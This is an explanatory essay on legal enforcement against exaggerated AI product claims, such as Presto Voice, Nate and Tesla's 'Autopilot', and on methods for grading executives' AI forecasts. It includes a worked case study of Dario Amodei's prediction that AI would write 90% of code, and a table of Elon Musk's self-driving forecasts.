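Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the product eliminated human order-taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the version that ran on Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text, which a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India read and used to enter the order. At first, workers entered every order this way. A more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023 still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

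Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but these rates left out interventions by the workers abroad and counted only those by restaurant staff. For most of the first year, the only units in commercial use ran on another company's AI, which Presto had described as its own. In January 2023 one executive complained internally that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained its reliance on people in detail only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. The SEC (2025) ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no penalty, citing its cooperation and its efforts to correct the problems. The lack of a penalty is striking because Presto had received about $59 million from two share sales during the period, even if the company was no longer in good shape.

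Albert Saniger's case is more serious because prosecutors have charged him personally. He founded Nate, which raised more than $40 million for a shopping app that supposedly let users buy from any online shop with a single tap. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, that he told investors the app worked "without human intervention" apart from rare cases. Prosecutors say the real automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. They also say he restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and called the data a trade secret.

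Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (Quinn Emanuel, June 2026), a law firm's review, calls his case the first about AI disclosure to proceed towards trial instead of settling. Most previous defendants settled without admitting anything, so courts have had little chance to say where liability ends. A verdict would help, but the alleged facts, if proved, would make a strong case for the prosecution, so it would reveal little about how courts would treat milder exaggeration.

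The former head of Kubient, an advertising-technology company, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Kubient's offering documents had claimed that its AI tool prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, although, according to the SEC, the company had analysed no actual data. Quinn Emanuel also notes an April 2026 indictment of officers at a company that claimed to sell AI-driven business automation. That case concerns the company's finances, so it is closer to ordinary accounting fraud than to exaggeration about AI.

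### Claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims to consumers without proving that the seller meant to deceive them. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, and its chair, Lina Khan, said "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Three of the cases involved businesses that promised consumers income from online shops with the help of AI. The operators of two of them, Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders, later accepted permanent bans on marketing business opportunities, according to an update to Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (2024).

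The fourth company, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether its service matched the work of a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Arnold & Porter's note *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) treats the deceptive-marketing cases as routine and the fifth, against Rytr, as novel. The FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving its users the means to deceive others through fake reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, after the Trump administration had told agencies to review earlier actions that might burden AI, but it continued to target ordinary false advertising.

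In a later case, Workado advertised a tool that it said could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general writing, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Workado's settlement, which became final in August 2025, barred it from making such claims without evidence. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. The FTC alleged that they had deceived customers about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service they sold.

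In 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement that would widen what it treats as AI deception. Under it, a company that alters its AI's outputs to comply with certain state laws could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal concerns what AI systems tell users and would not address executives' forecasts.

### Product names and demonstrations

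In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers about its driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive driver. The department objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and to descriptions of trips that would need no action from the driver. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers had to stay alert. By December 2025 it had renamed the second system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". That month the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had broken state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to comply first. In February 2026 the department said that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it dropped the suspension.

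Tesla kept both licences, and the process took about three and a half years. The finding still matters because a product name is more likely than a slogan to work as a factual claim. Buyers see the name every time they use the car, and fine print elsewhere has to overcome the impression it leaves.

Advertising a feature too early can also turn a forecast into a false statement. In June 2024 Apple presented a version of its assistant Siri that could use personal information from a customer's apps, and advertised the feature with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it postponed the feature and withdrew an advertisement showing it. In April the National Advertising Division, an American industry body that reviews advertisements, recommended that Apple drop or change its claim that its AI features were "available now". Apple agreed to follow the recommendation, which had no legal force.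 If Apple had said "coming next year" from the start, that would have been a forecast, and a critic would have needed evidence about what its engineers expected to challenge it.

Google's December 2023 video for its Gemini model appeared to show the model responding aloud, in real time, to a person drawing and moving objects. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts, and had shortened the delays. The video's description mentioned the shortened delays, but few viewers would have guessed the rest. The truck maker Nikola did something far worse, though not with AI. It filmed a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $125 million to settle with the SEC, Quinn Emanuel reports. Editing a demonstration can be acceptable, but the demonstration is still a claim about what the product can do now, whatever the presenter says about the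 future.

### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 similarly lets advertisers exaggerate in ways nobody is meant to take literally, but forbids misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. Authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority applies an industry code that requires advertisers to have such evidence before they publish. It can't fine them, and usually tells them to withdraw an advertisement that breaks the code. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, a government regulator, has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. These rules could stop a false claim about an AI product faster than a lawsuit, but they are no more useful against a sincere prediction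 about 2030.

### Sorting one sales pitch

Suppose the chief executive of Callwell, a fictional listed company, describes its AI telephone assistant on an earnings call. Callwell opened the call with the usual notice about forecasts, and its annual report lists specific risks.

| Sentence | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It handles 80% of customer calls with no human help." | Punishable if false | This is a measurable claim about the present. |
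| "It's a game changer." | Protected | This is puffery. |
| "We expect it to bring in $50 million next year." | Protected from shareholder suits | This is a revenue forecast with warnings, though the SEC could still ask what it rests on. |
| "Major banks are lining up to use it." | Unclear | It sounds like a boast but implies that particular customers exist. |
| "We've built it to run without staff by spring." | Unclear | What Callwell has built is a fact, while the date is a forecast. |
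| "By 2030, AI will answer every call in the world." | Protected in practice | This is an opinion about the world that nobody can yet refute. |

How the law treats these statements depends on facts that listeners can't see. If "no human help" means only that the client's own staff did nothing while contractors typed the replies, Callwell has repeated Presto's mistake. If no bank has done more than accept a brochure, the fourth sentence begins to resemble GenesisAI's claims about its partnerships. A court could also punish a false claim about the design in the fifth sentence while protecting the date.

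If Callwell made the same pitch in connection with its initial public offering, the $50 million forecast would lose its statutory protection. If it made the 80% claim in an advertisement to consumers, the FTC would have authority over the claim, and Callwell would need evidence for it whether or not its chief executive believed it.

### What the law leaves unchecked

The main gap in these rules is general forecasts about AI and the economy, the kind for which Altman, Amodei and Musk are best known. A leader can sincerely predict the same revolution every year, and be too early each time, without breaking any of the rules. The law has a good reason to allow this. If courts punished executives for forecasts that failed, executives would stop publishing them, and investors would lose the honest forecasts along with the rest. But the law also protects careless forecasters as much as careful ones.

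Enforcement against plain falsehoods is also patchy. The SEC filed 348 actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, down about 40% from 583 two years earlier, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that such counts aren't the most telling measure, and the SEC (2026) returned about $731 million to harmed investors that year, nearly triple the previous year's sum. WilmerHale expects the agency to become more active. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that it was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), though Reuters named no companies.

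The SEC is making this effort without a rule specific to AI claims. Its staff said in 2024 that companies should have a reasonable basis for what they say about AI's prospects, and an advisory committee recommended in December 2025 that companies define what they mean by AI. Neither was a Commission rule, according to EconoTimes. Definitions would help because a company that can call ordinary software AI can exaggerate with much less need to lie.

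Companies can also make their boldest claims where lawyers are least likely to look. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, argue that some use cautious wording in annual reports and make grander claims in videos and on social media. American fraud law covers those channels too, but someone has to notice the difference. Their data on Chinese listed companies suggest that regulators seldom do. A crude screen for heavy AI talk and low investment flagged 21,847 company-quarters as suspicious, while regulators had confirmed AI-related disclosure violations in 1,247. Many of the flagged companies were probably innocent, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure how many offenders escaped.

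The safe-harbour statute doesn't require anyone to update a forecast. If an executive predicts $50 million in revenue in January and privately gives up on that figure in March, the statute doesn't require a correction, although other rules may require disclosure later. Companies may never have to file a correction to a forecast about the wider world, such as when AGI will arrive.

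## How to turn a public statement into a forecast that can be scored

Journalists, researchers and bloggers do most of the checking of forecasts about the wider world. An executive's remark in an interview rarely includes everything needed to score it, and two graders who fill the gaps differently can reach opposite verdicts. A fair score depends largely on the choices a grader makes before looking at the result, and on whether the grader publishes them.

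### The procedure

The grader first finds the speaker's own words, including any hedges, in a transcript or recording and notes the date. Words such as "may" and "I'd guess" show how confident the speaker was. Headlines often drop them, and researchers sometimes do too. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They rewrote forecasts that a technology might exist if research went well as forecasts that it would exist. This made the forecasts easier to compare but treated cautious forecasters as though they had been certain.

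The grader then fixes the forecast's subject, the quantity to measure, the threshold and the deadline. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, supplied most of these in a 2025 forecast. According to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly scorecard, he guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents within 12 to 18 months, and added, "I don't mean autocomplete". The subject is Meta's own projects, the threshold is more than half, and the deadline is the end of the eighteenth month, so the grader only has to decide how to count code. Altman's forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 includes only a deadline. A grader can propose several thresholds for it and score each one, or list it as impossible to grade.

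The next choice is the data source, which should measure what the speaker predicted and, if possible, come from someone else. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists this as false because the number of American radiologists has grown. But Hinton was predicting how well AI would read scans, so the test should compare AI's accuracy with radiologists' rather than count radiologists. The count is relevant to the advice he gave at the same time, that people should stop training radiologists.

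After making those choices, the grader writes the resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the forecast came true. The rules should cover awkward cases, such as a source that gives a range instead of a figure, a statistic whose definition changes, or a near miss. The grader should write them before looking at the data, because anyone who already knows the answer will be tempted to choose the reading that gives the verdict they expected. With old forecasts, the grader usually does know roughly what happened, and the best safeguard is to write down every reasonable reading and score the forecast under each one.

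Grading should be simple. Each forecast came true, came partly true if the rule allows for that, failed, or can't be judged because the source gives no answer. Forecasts that can't be judged should stay on the list so that readers can see, for example, that only two of a leader's twenty forecasts could be checked.

Finally, the grader compares the result with the base rate, which is how often forecasts of the same kind have come true, and with what other people predicted. Forecasters deserve little credit for predicting something nearly certain, and may deserve little blame if they predicted something unlikely and it didn't happen. Comparisons between AI leaders and outside forecasters are fair only if both answered the same question at about the same time.

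### Measuring lateness and confidence

A verdict of "false" doesn't distinguish an event that arrived a month late from one that never arrived. The slippage ratio does:

slippage ratio = time the event took to arrive ÷ time the forecast allowed

Suppose a chief executive says in January 2020 that a home robot will be on sale within two years, and it goes on sale in January 2025. The ratio of actual time to forecast time is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the robot arrived on time, and a ratio below 1 means it was early. If the robot is still not on sale in January 2025, the ratio is at least 2.5, and that minimum rises every month until the robot goes on sale.

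In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions correctly lists this as a failure. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, after 39 years, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is 3.9. The ratio is useful because it shows that the predicted event did happen, almost three decades late.

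The ratio can mislead when the forecast is short. A product due in one month that takes three has a ratio of 3, the same as a ten-year project that takes thirty years, so a grader should also report the length of the delay. When a speaker gives a range, such as three to six months, it is usually fairer to use the later end, because the speaker allowed that much time.

The Brier score measures how well a forecaster's confidence matched events. It needs a probability for each forecast:

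Brier score = (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a company will launch a product this year, 60% that it will cut its prices and 30% that it will buy a rival. The company launches the product but does neither of the other things. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, which average about 0.16. Lower scores are better. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the analyst did better than that.

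The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 95% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.90, while a 60% forecast scores 0.36. Even good forecasters miss sometimes, so the score is informative only as an average over many forecasts.

Executives seldom state probabilities. A partial exception is Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). If he meant 75%, his Brier score will be about 0.06 if the forecast comes true and 0.56 if it doesn't. When a speaker gives no probability, the grader has to infer one, so the score partly reflects the grader's judgment.

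### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made a more famous forecast at the same event, on 10 March 2025, when asked about jobs. He described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. The first statement is a forecast with a deadline of 10 September 2025, while the second only raises a possibility.

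Amodei then qualified both predictions. Programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure, and as long as they did, AI would make them more productive. Press accounts tended to report the numbers without these qualifications. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* described a claim that AI would write 90% of the code "previously churned out by software developers", which sounds like a forecast that AI would replace them.

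Amodei gave a threshold and a deadline but did not say whose code he meant or how to count it, so his forecast has at least four reasonable readings.

| Reading | Result at six months | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all professional code in the world | Missed by a wide margin | More than 3 |
| 90% of the lines added to Anthropic's shared code | Probably missed | At least 2.3, on the company's published figure |
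| 90% of all code written at Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Disputed | About 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 90% of the work of making software, or of its value | Missed | Nobody can calculate it |

#### All code in the world

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (blocks of code) and ran it on 80 million contributions by 200,000 developers to open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the functions from American contributors by December 2024. This is better evidence than a survey because it doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own AI use, but it covers only public projects in one language.

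Company figures from around that time were similar. Google said in late 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put his company's share at 20% to 30% in April 2025. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The software company JetBrains put the share at 47% in its 2026 survey (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026).

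None of these figures covers all code, and EconoTimes notes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. But the forecast could have been right in September 2025 only if most of these figures were too low by half or more. Almost 19 months had passed by the time of the JetBrains survey, so the slippage ratio is more than 3 and still rising.

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had expected the forecast to look laughable on its anniversary. Instead, he concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines of code written that day, because people were using it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. Surveys of professionals would miss most of that software. However, Gruber's estimate was a guess, and it concerned March 2026, six months after the deadline.

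#### All code at Anthropic

Amodei has defended the forecast by pointing to his own company, Anthropic. In September 2025 he said that its AI model, Claude, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code there, a range that covers both meeting the forecast and missing it. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei replied, "not uniformly."

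*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is the most careful attempt to check this. It charitably took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone. It counted merged code, which is code that programmers have accepted into a shared code base that colleagues use or that may go into a product. It left out data that AI generates for training other AI, and probably scripts that somebody runs once and discards. It still counted code that people would never have bothered to write, if it was the kind of code they might have written.

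By that rule, Redwood estimated that Claude wrote about half of Anthropic's code in October 2025, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting all useful code, even scripts run once, would probably bring the overall figure closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood concluded that the forecast had probably failed and criticised Amodei for not clearly withdrawing the words "absolutely true", which journalists had repeated. Its estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't verify it either.

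Anthropic staff continued to give different figures for the share of the company's code written by AI. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs its coding agent, Claude Code, said "pretty much 100%". A spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). In May the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus", according to TechSpot.

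Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Leaders' estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code, which explains much of the difference. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of the code Claude writes, and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

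These statements give a rough date for the broad reading. The spokesperson's range suggests that Anthropic had not clearly passed 90% by late January 2026, about 10.6 months after the forecast, and Rao's remark suggests that it had by May, after about 14 months. Dividing those times by the six months Amodei allowed gives a slippage ratio between 1.8 and 2.3. Taking "absolutely true" at face value gives about 7 ÷ 6, or 1.2. The January range may have covered merged code alone, in which case the broader count could have passed 90% earlier.

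For merged code, the ratio of actual to forecast time is at least 2.3, unless gaps in Anthropic's records account for the shortfall. Redwood had expected the forecast to come true in 9 to 15 months, a ratio of 1.5 to 2.5. So if the forecast was about Anthropic, the best estimate is that it took roughly twice as long as Amodei said. That is a modest error by the standards of technology forecasting, and AI's share of merged code rose from the low single digits to over 80% in the same period.

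Anthropic supplied almost every number in this calculation, and the numbers make a product it sells look good. No outsider can count the company's code. To its credit, Anthropic published the lower figure, in a document that defines what it measured, even though its leaders had been quoting the higher one. Redwood had asked for this kind of disclosure because it trusts Anthropic's precise written claims more than Amodei's remarks in interviews.

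If a grader treats the twelve-month statement as a firm forecast that AI would write essentially all of Anthropic's code by March 2026, Cherny's remark supports the forecast, but the merged-code figure for May, a little over 80%, does not.

#### Lines and value

In Dwarkesh Patel's early 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said the forecast had come true "at least at some places", but he called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". From weakest to strongest, his tougher criteria were AI writing all the lines, AI doing 90% of an engineer's whole job (including testing software and writing memos), AI doing all of today's tasks, and demand for engineers falling by 90%. He dated the forecast to "eight or nine months ago", but more than ten had passed, which is a good reason to look up the original.

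The share of lines written by AI is a weak measure of how much of engineers' work it has replaced, because AI can add code without replacing any. Suppose an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day before AI still writes 100, while AI adds 900. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineer's work has not shrunk. Anthropic's figures look somewhat like this. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is about 1.6 times the 2024 total, although part of that came from other automatic tools.

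Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In 2025 Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

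The closest thing to a measure of AI's share of the work is an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share Claude led was under 1% in February, so on this reading the forecast clearly failed at its deadline.

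*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude judged how much of it AI had automated. Anthropic therefore used its own product to assess that product's contribution. The index covers research as well as programming, so it doesn't show the exact share for code.

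### The missing denominator

A list of failed forecasts can't show how often forecasts fail. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels each forecast either "closed", meaning falsified, or "open", so it has no category for forecasts that came true. If one executive makes 100 forecasts and misses 20, while another makes five and misses four, the first will have five times as many failures in such an archive despite being right 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the second. Companies create the opposite bias when they bring up only their successful forecasts.

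The way forecasts are selected can distort even a scorecard that includes successes. Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 had overestimated progress in AI, but described the collection as a convenience sample, meaning whatever was easy to find. Taylor adds that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. A list drawn from news stories has the same problem, because forecasts of little change seldom make the news.

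The remedy is to decide which forecasts to include before grading any of them. A reader of Taylor's scorecard suggested using software to collect and check every prediction by about a hundred influential people. Forecasters can also publish a fixed set of predictions and grade all of them, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks does every year with his own.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field produced by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025 that it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partial and 23 were misses. The report never edits the original wording, and it gives a reason for each verdict.

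The score depends on how much a partial result counts. If it counts for nothing, the score is 33 hits out of 69 forecasts, or 48%. The paper also gives a half-credit score, which is (33 + 13 × 0.5) ÷ 69, or 57%. Half credit is a convention, and the score would be 53% with a quarter credit and 62% with three-quarters. For the ten forecasts made in 2025, which produced two hits, five partials and three misses, half credit raises the score from 20% to 45%. The counts of hits, partials and misses are more useful to readers than any single percentage.

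A partial result can mean the right event at the wrong size, the right trend led by the wrong company, or a threshold that events approached but didn't cross. The forecasters decide which misses are close enough to count as partial results, and they advise readers to be suspicious of those verdicts. They also choose the questions, and many of their forecasts concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so 48% may be a good score. But they don't publish probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score to check.

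A July 2026 analysis scored the forecasts made up to 2024, giving half credit for partly correct ones. The forecasts scored 75% on the AI industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The forecasters had been better at predicting what technologists would do than what dealmakers and governments would do. The investment and geopolitics scores rest on only four forecasts each, so turning one miss into a hit would raise either score by 25 points.

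Most of the missed forecasts were wrong about timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They defend the strict grade by arguing that a forecast must be able to fail on timing alone.

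### How often older forecasts came true

A score of 48% on one-year forecasts is easier to interpret when compared with other forecasters' records. Kott and Perconti reviewed the few studies that have measured the accuracy of technology forecasts. In a 2013 study, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came no more than 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013, which is a slippage ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

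By that rule, about 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more. Long forecasts did worse even though the rule allows them a larger error in years, such as six years either way on a twenty-year forecast.

Albright's 2002 review is more encouraging. It covered forecasts made in 1967 about technology in the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. These results are compatible with those of Fye and colleagues because the two studies treated timing differently. A forecast about 2000 could be right whether the technology arrived in 1975 or 1999, while Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to a specific date. Computing also improved at an unusually steady rate over that period, which probably made it easier to predict.

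Kott and Perconti found that the 81 forecasts they scored were highly accurate, especially for technologies that collect and process information. They counted a technology as available if developers had successfully tested a prototype, somebody sold it, or any military used it, even experimentally. This is a test of whether a technology existed, so it suits forecasts of AI capability better than forecasts of AI's economic effects. They also reviewed a study that checked 18 predictions made in 1981 about mental health care in 2011 and found that 13 (72%) were right. Half of the 18 were predictions that something would not happen, which are often easier to get right.

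No study in the review covers forecasts that look as few months ahead as Amodei's. The closest success rates are about 38% for forecasts one to five years ahead, from Fye and colleagues, and 48% for forecasts one year ahead, from the State of AI Report. To infer a probability for Amodei's forecast, Redwood assumed he thought the event was equally likely to happen before or after 4.5 months, the middle of his range. That implies a chance of around 65% that it would happen within six months.

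On Redwood's reading, the forecast failed, so Amodei's Brier score is 0.65², or about 0.42. Someone who knew nothing about software and used the 38% base rate would have scored 0.38², or about 0.14. Redwood had predicted that the forecast would fail. It estimated that if it had published a full set of probabilities in advance, it would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the outcome slightly more than twice the probability he did.

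The result reverses if a grader accepts Amodei's statement of October 2025 and uses the 30% rule. The six-month deadline then stretches to early November, and the forecast succeeds. Amodei scores 0.35², or about 0.12, and the person who relied on the base rate scores 0.62², or about 0.38. The gap between the two scores is about the same size as before.

### Why graders disagree

Five people or publications assessed the 90% forecast within a year or so of it.

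| Grader | When | What they took it to cover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITPro | Soon after the six-month deadline | The whole industry | Nowhere near |
| Redwood Research | October 2025 | Merged code at Anthropic | Probably false |
| Taylor | End of 2025 | Something more meaningful than lines | False "in the relevant sense" |
| Amodei, speaking to Patel | Early 2026 | Lines at Anthropic and some customers | Came true, but a weak test |
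| Daring Fireball | March 2026 | All new lines of code | Perhaps true, but too simple |

Taylor, Amodei and ITPro disagree much less about the facts than their verdicts suggest. Taylor and Amodei both think that counting lines of code is a poor test, yet Taylor concluded that the forecast was false and Amodei that it had come true. ITPro and Amodei could both be right, since a claim can be far from true of the industry and nearly true of one company. A verdict is of little use without the interpretation of the forecast behind it.

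Headlines about the same document can give different numbers. When Anthropic published its figures in June 2026, The Decoder ran *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* and The Next Web ran *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The first headline used the leaders' estimate for all code, and the second used the measured share of merged code. A grader who relied on headlines could have scored the forecast as a hit or a miss, depending on which one they read.

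Written criteria reduce these disagreements but don't end them. Kott and Perconti asked ten senior Army scientists to grade the forecasts in their study on a scale from 0, not true at all, to 1, entirely true. Of the eight who graded the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. In such cases Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view, giving more weight to the scientists who knew the field best and to clear published evidence. They blamed the disagreement on vague forecasts, which left each expert to guess what the forecaster had meant. A "technology", for example, could mean a component, a complete system or something a soldier could now do.

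Harsh criticism, like harsh court rulings, could discourage leaders from making forecasts that anyone can check. Redwood acknowledged this risk. It promised to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term forecasts, and asked Anthropic for more of them, with clear criteria. Amodei could have prevented most of the argument about his forecast by saying there was a 65% chance that Claude would write 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's code by 10 September 2025, according to records the company would publish.

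## Predictions about driverless cars

Executives have been predicting when driverless cars will arrive since at least 2013, their longest record of dated forecasts about AI. Most of those dates have passed, and almost all the forecasts were too early, usually by years. But driverless taxis now carry hundreds of thousands of people a week, so the forecasts were wrong mostly about timing.

### What counts as driverless

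Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road, ready to take over. At level 4, the car drives itself within limits, such as a mapped area or fair weather, and nobody inside has to be ready to take over. Level 5 has no such limits, and no company claims to have reached it.

A level 4 taxi may still get help from people in an office, so the scale alone isn't always enough to grade a forecast. A grader also needs to know where those people are.

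| Who can step in | Services in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A person in the car | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for car owners; Tesla's taxis around San Francisco |
| Remote staff only | Waymo's taxis; Tesla's taxis in Texas and Florida |
| Nobody | No public taxi service |

Tesla's supervised driving software, whose earlier name a California regulator found misleading, has 1.7 million paying users, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has remote staff who respond to a car's requests for information or tell it which way to go. In California, they helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. Musk told shareholders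 in December 2026 that Tesla's staff can move a stuck taxi remotely, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

When a chief executive promised a self-driving car in 2016, most listeners probably imagined one that would never need human help. The industry has since delivered a taxi service that uses remote human help, later than promised, but not yet one that works without it.

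### Musk's forecasts

Musk has made at least one forecast about self-driving Teslas in every year since 2013. These are the main ones.

| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2013 | Teslas can drive 90% of miles themselves | Sept 2016 | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Dec 2017 | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without a human touch | End of 2017 | Missed |
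| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road | End of 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of level 5 complete | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Jan 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin | June 2025 | Partly met: rides began on 22 June with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat |
| June 2025 | A new car drives itself from the factory to its buyer | 28 June 2025 | Met |
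| July 2025 | Driverless taxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sept 2025 | No safety driver in the taxis | End of 2025 | Missed: the first few went without one three weeks later |
| Jan 2026 | Production of the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, begins | April 2026 | Met, at a very slow rate |
| Jan 2026 | Driverless Teslas in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss: eight metropolitan areas by early December |
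| Dec 2026 | Unsupervised driving works "everywhere on Earth" | End of 2027 | Open |

The table leaves out many similar statements. Between 2014 and 2023, Musk forecast more than a dozen times that Teslas would drive themselves by a particular date, and every forecast failed. He hedged some of them, calling coverage of half the population "at least our goal", subject to regulators' approval, but he expected the million robotaxis "next year for sure". At the end of 2025, Tesla was carrying passengers only in Austin, with monitors, and around San Francisco, with drivers.

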